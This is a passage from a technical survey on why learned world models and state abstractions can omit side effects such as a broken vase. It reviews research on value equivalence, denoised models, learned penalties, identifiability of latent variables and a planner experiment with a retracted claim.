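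A longer horizon might help with such objects for the same reason it helped with the vase. To keep unstable directions in the learned state, *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (October 2026) predicts the whole sequence of actions from the first and last embeddings, whereas AC-State predicts only the first action.

### Things the agent never changed in training

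Lamb and colleagues define the exogenous part as what can never interact with the agent. An encoder learns only from what the agent did in training, so it may also discard things the agent could have controlled but didn't. This happened in their house-navigation experiment. The simulator lets an agent control its camera's vertical angle, but the researchers changed the angle at random and trained the model to predict only movements between viewpoints. AC-State removed the angle as noise, as the researchers intended, but the angle was exogenous only because of which actions they had recorded.

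Ivashkov and colleagues compared two cases using the same triangle, which could move and turn. When the agent controlled both its position and orientation, images reconstructed from the embeddings showed a sharp triangle at the right angle. When the triangle turned at random and the agent controlled only its position, the images showed a round blur in the right place.

Neither paper applies this to side effects, but it implies that an object the agent could affect but never has will look exogenous. For example, a robot that has never raised its arm would treat a vase on a high shelf as background. The theorems rule this out by assuming a policy that tries every action in every endogenous state. Such a policy will eventually reach the shelf, but it can take a long time. In Lamb and colleagues' maze, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, so the chance of taking 20 random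 steps without a reset was (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. A random policy reached no more than a quarter of the maze.

Choosing rarely visited states as goals solved that problem in the maze, but this method counts visits to the *learned* states. If the encoder has already merged the intact and broken vase into one state, visits to both are counted together, and the agent has no reason to explore a frequently visited room further. Dietterich and colleagues had ended their paper with the related open question of how an agent should explore to learn the split. For breakable things, such exploration belongs in a simulator or a room with replaceable vases.

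Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that is irrelevant to the training actions but needed for later tasks, and write, "we consider this a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable while the agent keeps the same actions, because it cannot affect what the encoder dropped, but not once the agent is given a new action. If the agent that could only move the triangle gains the ability to turn it and keeps its old encoder, it can turn the triangle to any angle while the embedding stays almost the same.

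## 2020–2023: Models that keep only what the task needs

An encoder trained to infer actions keeps what the agent controls. Other researchers train models to keep only what affects the agent's reward, usually because a model's capacity is limited. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) reports an experiment with a simulated cheetah that learns to run. The smallest of three models did nearly as well as the largest when the background was plain, but when it was complex, features irrelevant to running took up most of the model's capacity.

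A model that leaves out the background can use the freed capacity to represent the cheetah's legs. But if anything that doesn't affect the reward counts as background, the model can also leave out a vase that the agent could break.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly what such a model may get wrong. They consider planners that start from a guess v, which gives every state a number, and improve it step by step. For a policy π, one step replaces v with

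$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

where A is the action that π picks in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. The new value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted old value of the state that follows. This calculation, a *Bellman update*, uses the model only to supply r and S′.

Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

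$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in V$$

where the tilde marks the second model's update. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same results from both models, so the designer can choose the one that is easier to learn. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models. Once Π and V contain everything, only the true model remains, provided the learner can represent it.

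In the room with the vase, 16 states and two routes make 32 combinations of state and action. For each combination, a model needs probabilities for 16 next states. These sum to 1, so there are 32 × 15 = 480 numbers to learn. Suppose V contains every function that ignores the vase. That is enough for the delivery task, because a broken vase doesn't slow the robot down. An equivalent model must then predict the box, the floor and the lamp correctly, but in each of the 32 combinations it can assign any probability to the vase being whole afterwards. In one of these models the vase survives the straight route, which is a missing influence. If the planner's value estimates are always the same for a whole vase and a broken one, the designer can drop the vase variable.

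One more function would rule out these errors. Let v be 1 in states with a whole vase and 0 in the others. For the straight route from the start, the true model gives an update of r, while the model in which the vase survives gives r + γ. Requiring the right update for this function determines all 32 probabilities. A random score for each of the 16 states, like the auxiliary goals in Turner's early grid worlds, would almost certainly work too, because it would score a whole vase and a broken one differently. In either case, the training data must record the vase's condition.

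Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with ordinary ones, which are trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They limited the capacity of both kinds of model and used each to plan in tasks that involved navigating a four-room maze, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, often by the widest margin when capacity was most limited. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence also underlies MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage over classical methods.

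The principle permits omissions but doesn't require them, since the true model is equivalent to itself for any Π and V. The learner leaves the vase out of its model only when limited capacity or a preference for simple models leads it to.

### The bird outside the window

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, go further and build the omission into the model. They sort information by whether the agent's actions influence it and whether it affects the reward. In their example, a person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible:

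| | Affects the sunlight | Doesn't affect the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the curtain influences it | The curtain | A resting bird, which flies off in fright |
| Opening the curtain doesn't influence it | The weather | A distant plane |

Wang and colleagues treat the weather, the plane and the bird as noise because the best plan is to open the curtain regardless of what they do. But frightening the bird is a side effect. It belongs in the same cell of the table as breaking the vase and any other side effect that doesn't affect the reward.

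Their full method divides the state into three parts, x, y and z:

$$P(x', y', z' \mid x, y, z, a) = P(x' \mid x, a)\; P(y' \mid y)\; P(z' \mid x', y', z, a)$$

The reward is the sum of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y. The agent can't influence y. It can influence z, but z doesn't affect x, y or the reward. The planner therefore needs only x. Many divisions into x, y and z fit the same data, including one that puts everything into x, so the training objective also penalises information in x. In the room, this penalty pushes the vase into z, so a planner that works only with x can't detect that the vase has broken.

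The paper's three-part model is designed to drop unrewarded side effects, but most of the experiments, including the main results, used a simpler version without z. That version removes only what the agent can't influence, so a bird or a vase has to stay in x. Wang and colleagues preferred it because the three-part version took longer to train (26 hours instead of 23 on one task) and sometimes performed worse.

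In one of those experiments, a simulated robot arm pressed a button that turned a television picture green, while the lights flickered and the camera shook. Loose blocks on the desk were controllable but irrelevant to the reward. Wang and colleagues report that the model kept changes in the arm, the button, the desk light and the greenness of the picture, and treated the rest as noise. According to the model's equations, it should also keep a block that the arm knocked over, but they don't mention any such block in their results.

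Removing noise improved task performance. On three simulated movement tasks with videos playing in the background, the method scored 598 on average, compared with 228 for Dreamer, a world model that reconstructs the whole image. Without the videos, Dreamer was slightly ahead, at 849 to 801. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), however, describes the method's performance among distractions as moderate and variable.

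### Do newer world models still drop it?

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, measured what different training signals preserve. The images were 12 × 12 pixels, with one bit of information in a corner patch. In some versions the agent's action switched the bit, and in some the reward depended on it. After training, a simple classifier tried to read the bit from the learned state, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for a bit that the agent controlled:

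| Training signal | Bit affects the reward | Bit doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 100% | 100% |
| Predict the next learned state | 51% | 51% |
| Predict the next learned state and the reward | 100% | 51% |

The last row shows the loss that matters for side effects, because adding the reward brought back the bit the task needed but not the other, although the agent could see and control both equally well. The middle row shows that a learner can lose a controllable feature even without filtering by reward. Pendharkar was mainly interested in features that the agent needs but can't control, and considered it a waste of capacity to represent a controllable, unrewarded feature. The environments were deliberately tiny, so the experiment shows that the loss can happen, but not how often it does.

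Other recent models don't filter this way. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) uses a large general-purpose network to predict future observations and a separate small one to predict rewards. *WorldPlanner* (2025) trains its model to predict camera images using play data, which a robot collects without pursuing a particular goal. If a vase breaks in such data, training pushes the model to predict the broken vase, whatever the task. To penalise the breakage, a planner would still need a way to recognise it in the predicted image.

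### Six routes to an incomplete goal

Hand-built models are often just as narrow, because an agent's state may include only the features its task requires. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues list ten methods for avoiding side effects and mark five as suitable only for effects the agent can observe.

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, make a similar complaint about relative reachability, attainable utility and a method that rewards an agent for staying able to do future tasks. They add that all three need a period of learning before they work. An agent that learns in the real world can do damage before its penalty is ready, and what it learns in a simulator may not carry over. They argue these points without experiments, and concede that attainable utility may need only a learnable value function rather than a fully observable world.

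The survey also includes real accidents. One robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house as it kept cleaning. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and sucked it in, which is a clear case of merged states.

Klassen and colleagues asked how a learned model changes the risk. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two usually fit together, because describing how a robot moves past a vase forces that person to think about the vase. With a learned model, somebody else may write the goal without knowing what the model contains. They describe six routes to a goal that leaves something out, which correspond to the room as follows:

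| Route | In the room | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person doesn't realise that the side effect can happen | Nobody thinks of the vase | Registered but unpenalised |
| 2. The person misunderstands what a variable refers to | The goal includes *vase intact*, but a cracked vase still counts as intact | Merged states, if the variable is too coarse |
| 3. The person doesn't know that a variable exists | The model tracks the vase, but the person can't tell | Registered but unpenalised |
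| 4. The model has no variable for the side effect | Nobody can write the vase into the goal | Missing variable |
| 5. The model wrongly rules the side effect out, and the person relies on it | The model predicts that the vase will survive | Missing influence |
| 6. The person expects the system to use common sense | The person assumes that "deliver the box" includes "don't break things" | Registered but unpenalised |

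The match for route 2 is loose. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a person who doesn't know how small an object must be to count as *small*. That misunderstanding can spoil a goal even when the variable is fine-grained enough to show the damage.

### A vocabulary that can show the damage

In routes 1, 3 and 6, the model can predict damage that the goal doesn't forbid. Klassen and colleagues base their more hopeful argument on this ability. They argue that a general-purpose model learned from data might have a very large number of variables, including many that its users never thought about. A planner could then detect a side effect before acting, and either avoid it or ask someone about it.

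The example is the Canadian wildlife domain, in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every grid cell it touches, and a beaver and a raccoon can't cross oily cells. The goal doesn't involve oil or animals, but the model has a variable for whether each cell is oily, and rules for how the truck spreads oil and how oil blocks the animals. The truck can also clean cells, so a planner that takes the oil into account can leave the animals a way through.

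Klassen and colleagues' simplest planner counts changed variables. It treats the starting value of every variable as a *soft goal*, which it can leave unmet for a penalty. Each oily cell adds to the penalty and each cleaned cell reduces it, even though the assigned goal doesn't mention oil. But if the truck has time to clean only one cell, and one cell blocks the beaver's only path, the planner has no reason to choose that cell, because cleaning any cell lowers the count by one. Two other planners avoid this problem by minimising how many goals become unreachable for the animals, but someone has to supply the list of possible goals.

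Klassen and colleagues wrote the wildlife model by hand and deliberately included the oil, so the example shows what a planner can do with the right variables, but not whether a learning algorithm would find them. They acknowledge this, and urge researchers to build models that learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective needs. Otherwise, they write, safety methods "will be inadequate on learned representations". Their advice conflicts with the three-part version of Denoised MDPs, which tries to remove those extra effects.

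### Learning a penalty from people

If the model lacks the variable, the information has to come from outside, for example from a person who chooses the plan. Klassen and colleagues discuss earlier work on a planner that offers a user several different plans because it has incomplete information about the user's preferences. Somebody who sees both routes across the room can pick the one that goes around the vase, even if the model doesn't represent the vase. But this requires the planner to offer both routes, and without a variable for the vase, it might offer two straight routes that differ only in whether the lamp is on. Comparing plans also takes effort that people can't always spare.

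Another is to learn a penalty from human feedback, as the box-pushing robot in the first section did. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, limit what such a penalty may cost the task. The agent keeps its model and its task, and treats avoiding damage as a second objective that ranks below the first. It first works out V*, the best value it could achieve on the task alone. Then it looks for the policy with the smallest learned penalty among those that satisfy

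$$V^* - V^\pi \le \delta$$

where V^π is the policy's value for the task and δ, the *slack*, is the most the task may lose. In the room, the round route takes two minutes longer than the straight one. With two minutes of slack, the robot goes round once it has learned that people object to the straight route. With one minute, it goes straight however strongly they object. For this reason, the survey calls the method unsuitable for safety-critical damage. What it offers in return is a known limit on the cost to the task.

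According to the survey, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the damage. The 2020 experiments also showed that the kind of feedback an agent receives biases which actions it identifies as harmful. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to teams, where the agents' combined actions can cause damage.

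Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, point out that the 2020 method divides an agent's total slack among the states and allows each only (1 − γ) times the total. They tested the method on a robot that pushes a box over a rug and can wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5. With a total slack of 5 and γ = 0.99, each state is allowed only 0.05, so the robot can never use the sheet. It dirtied the rug even when it had a perfect model of the damage. Their own planner can use the whole slack at once, and it wrapped the box.

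### Predicting damage from the agent's history

Srivastava and colleagues focused mainly on damage that depends on a whole trip. A passenger may tolerate a self-driving car that splashes through one puddle at speed, but not one that does it constantly. If the car's state doesn't include a count of puddles, that state is the same after the first splash as after the tenth, so any penalty based on a single state and action is the same in both cases.

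They added a *finite state controller*, a small machine whose nodes act as a memory. The method has five steps:

1. A labelling function converts each step of a trip into a few yes/no facts. For the car, these are whether it drove through a puddle near pedestrians, whether it drove through a puddle with nobody nearby, whether it was going fast and whether it reached its destination.
2. The controller moves from one node to another according to these facts.
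3. At the end of the trip, it predicts a category, such as no damage, mild damage or severe damage.
4. A statistical procedure estimates the probabilities of these moves and predictions from past trips for which the category is known.
5. The planner treats each pair of a controller node and a state of the world as one combined state. It then solves a linear program, much like Zhang and colleagues', that limits the expected frequency of each kind of damage and the total loss on the task.

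Both tests used a 15 × 15 grid. In the first, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild damage, and dirtying more counted as severe. After training on 75 trips, a controller with eight nodes predicted the right category for 91% of 305 new trips. A controller with four nodes was right for 67%. In the driving test, a controller with seven nodes was trained on 300 trips and was right for 89% of 1,155 others.

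With each controller, the planner then looked for a policy that did no damage at all. This table gives the share of 10,000 simulated runs that ended in mild or severe damage when the task could lose up to 20% of its value:

| Method | Box on the rug | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid damage | 97% | 100% |
| 2020 method with a perfect penalty model | 98% | 99% |
| Finite state controller | 0% | 0% |

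The comparison puts the 2020 method at a disadvantage, because its designers built it for damage from single actions. The controller also needed enough slack. With 15% slack, the planner found an acceptable policy for the car but not for the box.

A memory of this kind can sometimes replace a missing variable. Suppose the robot delivers two boxes every morning, its model has no variable for the vase, and somebody puts out a new vase each night. The first straight trip breaks the vase, and the second does no further harm. A controller that receives only whether the robot took the straight route can move to a second node after the first such trip and stay there. The current node then shows whether the vase is intact, as long as only the robot's own trips change the vase. If a person moves the vase to a shelf at noon, the robot's history won't record it.

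The controller can remember only what the labelling function outputs. Srivastava and colleagues assume that somebody supplies this function as part of the problem. It computes its labels from the agent's own states and actions. If the car's state doesn't include puddles, the function can't indicate that the car drove through one, and giving the controller a longer memory doesn't help.

### What feedback cannot convey

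An agent can link feedback only to things it represents. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, note that feedback is often expensive and that the speed of learning depends on how the agent represents its state. If the state leaves out the feature that makes an action harmful, the agent can't learn from feedback when to avoid that action. Suppose a vase stands in a robot's path on some mornings and on a shelf on others. A person will object to the straight route on some days and approve it on others. A robot without a variable for the vase's position receives conflicting feedback on the same action in what it represents as the same state. With more feedback, it can better estimate how often people object, but it still can't tell whether they would object today.

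Feedback also fails to carry over when the vase moves. Suppose the vase has always stood on the straight route, and the robot has learned from people's objections to go round. If somebody then moves the vase onto the round route, the robot keeps going round and breaks it, because its penalty applies to the straight route rather than to the vase. If people now object to the round route as well, the robot penalizes both routes and can't work out which one is safe. The people giving feedback know that the vase is the problem, but they can't convey this by scoring routes.

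## 2019–2026: Whether the right variables can be learned, and what it costs to miss them

The people who score a robot's routes already have a concept of a vase, but a robot with only a camera has to find its variables in the images. Machine learning researchers call such variables *latent* because the learner has to infer them from what it observes. A set of latent variables is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, except for the name and scale of each variable. Fodor's fridgeons had raised the worry that nothing makes one set of variables the right one, and that worry is largely justified for a learner that only watches.

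### Why watching is not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that passive data cannot single out one set of independent latent variables without further assumptions. Take a camera that photographs a table after somebody has put down a box and a vase at random. Let u be the box's position along the table and v the vase's. Suppose the two are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

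$$p = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables p and q are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. One network could draw the photograph from u and v. Another could take p and q, work out u and v from them, and draw the same photograph. The two networks produce any given photograph with equal probability, so no number of photographs favours either pair of variables. But sliding the box by one unit changes u by 1 and leaves v unchanged, while p and q both change by about 0.71.

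This mixing works because of a special property of the bell curve. Locatello and colleagues extend it to any independent variables that have a probability density:

1. Replace each variable's value with the probability of drawing a value at most that large. This turns every variable into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each number into the corresponding point on the bell curve.
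3. Rotate the variables so that each new one depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas turn the values (0.5, 0.9) into p = 0.82 and q = 0.18. Raising only the first variable to 0.9 changes both, to p = 0.97 and q = 0.50. Infinitely many rotations are possible, and the resulting sets of variables all fit the data equally well.

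An agent that learns p and q loses no information, so it can still detect a moved vase. As with the fridge code, errors arise when a planner applies the persistence assumption. Suppose the box and the vase are both at 0, and the planner represents "move the box to 1" as "set p to 1 and leave q alone". These values decode to 0.71 for both the box and the vase. The model therefore predicts that moving the box also moves the vase, and gets the box's position wrong.

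The theorem does not rule out success in practice. Real images have structure that a learner's built-in biases might match, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may therefore converge on the true variables. Locatello and colleagues looked for such cases by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some models separated the variables well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without already knowing the true variables.

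### Interventions with known targets

Data in which somebody acts on the world can rule out the wrong variables. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses sequences of images in which an intervention sometimes changes a variable, such as an object's colour. At each step, the learner is also told which variables, if any, the intervention targeted, but not what values it set.

The network sorts its latent coordinates into one group per target and one leftover group. To predict a group's next values, it can use only the previous state and that group's yes/no entry. If a group mixed the box's position with the vase's, the network would need both entries to predict it well, so training favours groups that keep the two positions separate.

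This fails for two variables that interventions always target together or never target at all. Lippe and colleagues prove that several ways of separating the two may then fit the data. The method also recovers only the part of a variable that interventions can change. Their example is a ball in one of two boxes, where an intervention moves the ball to the other box but keeps its position relative to the walls. The method learns a variable for which box the ball is in and puts the relative position in the leftover group.

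On rendered images of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting varied, the better of two versions predicted the true variables with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Each group carried almost no information about the other variables.

How CITRIS would represent a vase depends on the labels. If the only label is the robot's route, everything the route changes belongs in one group, including the box's position and the vase's condition. The model still represents the breakage, but a penalty that counts changed groups doesn't increase when the vase breaks, because delivering the box changes that group anyway. A separate group for the vase requires labelled interventions on the vase, so whoever supplies those labels must already have thought of it. If nothing ever breaks the vase during training, its condition goes into the leftover group with the image noise.

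### Sparse influences

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, need no such labels. Their method infers the latent variables and the arrows between them at the same time, with a penalty for each arrow. They show that, under certain conditions, mixed-up variables need more arrows than the true ones.

Their example has a tree, a robot and a ball on a line. Each object's next position depends on its present one. The tree can stop the robot, both the tree and the robot can deflect the ball, and the agent's action steers only the robot. That makes six arrows between positions and one from the action, or seven in total. Suppose a learner replaces the positions of the robot and the ball with two mixtures of them, as p and q did for the box and the vase. The action now influences both mixtures, and each mixture depends on the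 tree and on both old mixtures. With the tree's own arrow, the total is nine. A learner that prefers fewer arrows therefore keeps the objects separate. The same preference for short effect lists selected the plain bits over the fridge code, and here a proof supports it.

One sufficient condition on the arrows is that every variable influences its own next value and no two variables influence each other. If the ball could also push the robot back, this condition would fail, and so would the theorem's more general one, because no combination of shared parents and children would distinguish the ball from the robot. The theorem also assumes that the variables are continuous, that their influences are sufficiently complex, and that the model fits the data perfectly.

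In tests on synthetic data with ten latent variables, a moderate penalty separated the variables better than no penalty and recovered more of the true arrows. Too strong a penalty removed true arrows, as a strict threshold did for the early structure learners.

### Pictures taken before and after

A third kind of data is paired observations. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, give the learner one image from before a random intervention and one from after it, without saying what the intervention targeted. Everything the intervention doesn't affect, including the random influences on other variables, is the same in both images.

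The box and the vase show why this helps. In some pairs only u differs, and in others only v. Described in terms of p and q, both variables differ in every such pair, so the pairs rule out p and q as separate targets. The general proof has to allow for variables that influence one another, and goes roughly as follows:

1. With n variables, all the pairs that share a target lie on their own surface of n + 1 dimensions, because the n old values and one new value determine everything else.
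2. Any other set of variables that fits the same pairs must map each of these surfaces onto one of its own. Every target in one description therefore corresponds to exactly one target in the other.
3. The intervention sets its target to a value that doesn't depend on the old state. The matching variable in the other description must then depend on that target alone, so it is the same variable on a different scale.

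Brehmer and colleagues assume that the variables are real numbers, that each intervention targets at most one variable, and that every variable is a target in some of the pairs. Their trained models recovered the variables and the arrows from simple images, including simulated pictures of a robot arm operating light switches. A version that represented the arrows explicitly was harder to train because it could get stuck on a wrong set of arrows.

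Whether a vase is whole is a yes/no variable, so neither this theorem nor Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem covers it directly. All three methods also assume that an image, apart from noise, reveals the value of every variable. That assumption fails if the vase has a crack on the far side, where the image doesn't show it, however much data the robot collects.

### A test with real light

The theorems describe what unlimited data and perfect training would achieve. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three methods on a real optical device with a lamp that mixes red, green and blue light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The experimenters set the brightness of each colour and the angle of each filter, so they can check whether a method recovers these five values.

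CITRIS, which had scored an R² of 0.98 on rendered teapots, averaged 0.09 on the real images. It scored only 0.12 on noise-free simulated images of the same device, so camera noise was not the main reason. A method that compares data from different interventions reached a correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on the simulated images but only 0.29 on the real ones. The third method, which combines the camera with other sensors, recovered the colours of the light but not the filter angles.

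A network trained with the true settings as labels could read all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have made CITRIS succeed. They also left out a step from the original CITRIS experiments that selects the best model by comparing it with the true variables, which a robot in a new room wouldn't have. They tested only one device, but its images are far simpler than those of a kitchen, so the result is a serious warning about relying on the theorems in practice.

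### Finite factored sets

Researchers in *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have taken a different approach to choosing variables. *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Scott Garrabrant's theory. Judea Pearl's standard theory of causal inference starts from a given collection of variables, whereas Garrabrant's starts from a set of possible states and considers every way of dividing it into parts. A variable is one such division, grouping together the states in which it has the same value.

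A *factorization* of the set is a collection of divisions such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one state. The fridge bit f and one particle bit x from the earlier example together have four states. If y is 1 exactly when f and x differ, then the pairs f and x, f and y, and x and y are all factorizations of those four states, and nothing in the definition ranks one above the others.

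Probabilities can narrow the choice, because the theory's main theorem connects the structure of a factorization with statistical independence. Suppose the fridge is on 30% of the time and the particle is on the right 20% of the time, independently. Then y is 1 80% of the time when the fridge is on and 20% of the time when it is off, so f and y cannot be separate factors. Since x and y are also dependent, only the pair f and x works. But if f and x are both fair coins, y is independent of each of them, and the probabilities can't narrow the choice among the three pairs.

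This result is compatible with the theorem about images, which concerns continuous variables and a learner that can transform each one to follow a bell curve. The theory would provide a factorization identified by patterns of independence. Garrabrant uses these patterns to infer which variables come earlier in time, but they do not show which variables people care about.

In the part on inferring time, *Finite Factored Sets* looks for a factored model behind the observed outcomes instead of factoring the outcomes themselves, so two situations can differ in the model even if no observation distinguishes them. The model could therefore include a vase that the robot can't see. But if the observations have the same probabilities whether the vase is whole or broken, they give the robot no reason to include it.

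### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, concerns two agents that predict the same observations but may use different latent variables. It gives a pair of conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variable has a counterpart in the other's model.

- *Mediation*: once you know the variable, one camera's picture says nothing more about the other's.
- *Redundancy*: either picture alone is enough to work out the variable.

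If both cameras clearly show whether the vase is whole, and their pictures are otherwise unrelated, "vase whole" meets both conditions. Any model that explains why the two pictures agree must contain that information in some form. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation between agents. They suggest that an agent with limited capacity will often come to represent such variables, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the observations share.

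This is a reason to hope that a robot and its owner will both have a variable for the vase. It applies only to an agent that tries to predict the pictures, not to a model trained to keep only what affects reward. A crack that only one camera can see fails the redundancy condition. If the vase is whole in every picture the robot has seen, a variable for whether it is broken would explain no agreement between cameras, so the robot can do without one.

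The conditions also don't determine how a model divides information into variables; they only guarantee which information two models have in common. If both cameras show the box as well as the vase, the natural latent combines the box's position and the vase's condition, and any reversible recoding of the two works equally well. To separate them, an agent would need observations that share information about the vase but not about the box.

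### A planner that acts on the wrong coordinate

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, measured how much worse a planner performs with the wrong variables. The experiment uses seven synthetic worlds, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable is a number whose next value depends on the current values of its parent variables, plus some noise. An action sets a variable to a chosen value, which affects the other variables only from the next step on. The agent observes every variable with slight noise and learns from 10,000 steps, about half of which include a random action.

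One variable in each world is the safety variable, and an action is unsafe if that variable reaches a threshold within three steps. Madapathi picked the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so a planner has to follow an action's effects through the arrows. In each of 300 episodes, the planner considers six actions:

1. It simulates each action for three steps with its learned model.
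2. It discards every action whose simulation reaches the threshold.
3. From the rest, it takes the one with the best predicted value for a separate goal variable. If none is left, it declines to act, which is the right choice in a quarter of the episodes.

Some worlds are harder than others, so Madapathi compares each planner with two reference planners. The oracle simulates the true world without its noise, though it too starts from the blurred observation. The other reference planner predicts that nothing will change. If v is the share of episodes in which a planner takes an unsafe action,

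$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{oracle}}}{v_{\text{no change}} - v_{\text{oracle}}}$$

A score of 0 matches the oracle, and a score of 1 matches the no-change planner, whose model is missing every influence. In one of the smaller worlds, the oracle took an unsafe action in 3.7% of episodes and the no-change planner in 37.7%. A planner that took one in 7.6% of episodes therefore scores (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11.

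The model under test has a separate small network for each variable and learns which other variables feed into each network. Training adds a penalty for each of these links. Madapathi ran the model once with the observed variables and once with latent variables that an encoder learned from them. For comparison, three unstructured models predicted every variable from all the variables.

| Model | Score with 10 variables | Score with 20 variables |
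|---|---|---|
| Observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Observed variables, with the true arrows supplied | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Best unstructured model, with actions corrected | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Learned latent variables, with actions corrected | 0.34 | 0.69 |

With the observed variables, the model recovered every arrow in the smaller worlds and missed two to four of about 60 in the larger ones. With latent variables, it did worse than all the unstructured models, and in the larger worlds it was barely safer than predicting no change.

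The main cause is the error that p and q illustrated. When an action sets observed variable 3, the latent model sets its own coordinate 3, but nothing in the training makes the two correspond. The decoder can compensate for the mismatch when the model predicts one step after a familiar action. Over three steps, or after an unfamiliar action, the error spreads. The learned arrows also connect the wrong coordinates; in the smaller worlds, which have 8 to 15 true arrows, the latent model got about eight wrong on average.

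### Correcting the action from outside

The rows marked "with actions corrected" use a partial repair. The planner uses the model to predict what would happen with no action, overwrites the observed variable that the action sets, and continues the simulation from there. For the latent model, this cut the error of three-step predictions by almost two thirds and halved the score in the smaller worlds. The repair also helped the unstructured models, so part of their disadvantage came from how they represented actions.

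The designer has to know which variables each action sets directly. In Madapathi's worlds, the list of these variables is always complete. Suppose a designer applies the same repair to the robot with the box, but lists only the box's position as set by the straight route. The planner would then predict the vase's next condition as if the robot had stayed where it was. Any direct effect the designer forgets is left out of the planner's predictions, as it was under Reiter's completeness assumption.

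The recorded actions in this experiment had known targets, which CITRIS uses to learn its variables. The latent model wasn't built to use this information as CITRIS does, and it had no identifiability guarantee. The result therefore shows what can go wrong when a model relies on its latent variables happening to line up with the actions, but it doesn't test methods designed to make them line up.

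### How far the result carries

Madapathi describes the setting as the most favourable one for the model with observed variables, because the worlds follow the same kind of equations as the model and the agent sees every variable that matters. The observations always include the safety variable, so no agent in the study has a missing variable, and the experiment tests only wrong or missing influences.

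Some of the comparisons are also close. In the smaller worlds, the model with observed variables was safer than the best unstructured one in only eight of 15 paired runs, which is no better than chance. Its lead was clearer when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. On those actions it scored 0.18, against 0.28 for the best unstructured model, and was safer in at least 13 of the 15 runs. The results for larger worlds rest on only two sets of arrows.

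The strongest evidence that learned variables need not fail comes from latent models trained without the penalty on arrows. In the smaller worlds, one of these models scored 0.35 without any correction of its actions, about half the 0.68 of the version with the penalty (lower is better). A second model, which also received data on what would have happened under a different action, scored 0.20, the best result in the study for single-variable actions. Neither was run in the larger worlds. Removing arrows seems to help when they connect the variables that the actions set, but to do damage when they connect mixtures of those variables.

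An earlier version of the paper reported that the latent model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a standard type of neural network. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the model had learned no arrows. He had taken an error count of 8 as a sign that the model had learned the graph precisely, but the graph had 8 true arrows and the model had missed them all. The model still looked safe because actions in the old test directly set the safety or goal variable, so a planner never needed to follow an arrow. The Transformer did badly because the unsafe values lay outside the range it had trained on. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Perhaps the paper's most useful finding for testing agents for side effects is that a model missing every indirect influence can pass a safety test that involves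 only direct effects.

### Independent evidence when the variables are given

The advantage of sparse models over given variables doesn't rest on Madapathi's worlds alone. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, had found something similar in two other simulators. Their method, CDL, decides on each arrow with a single test, which asks how much worse the prediction of variable j gets if the model may no longer look at variable i:

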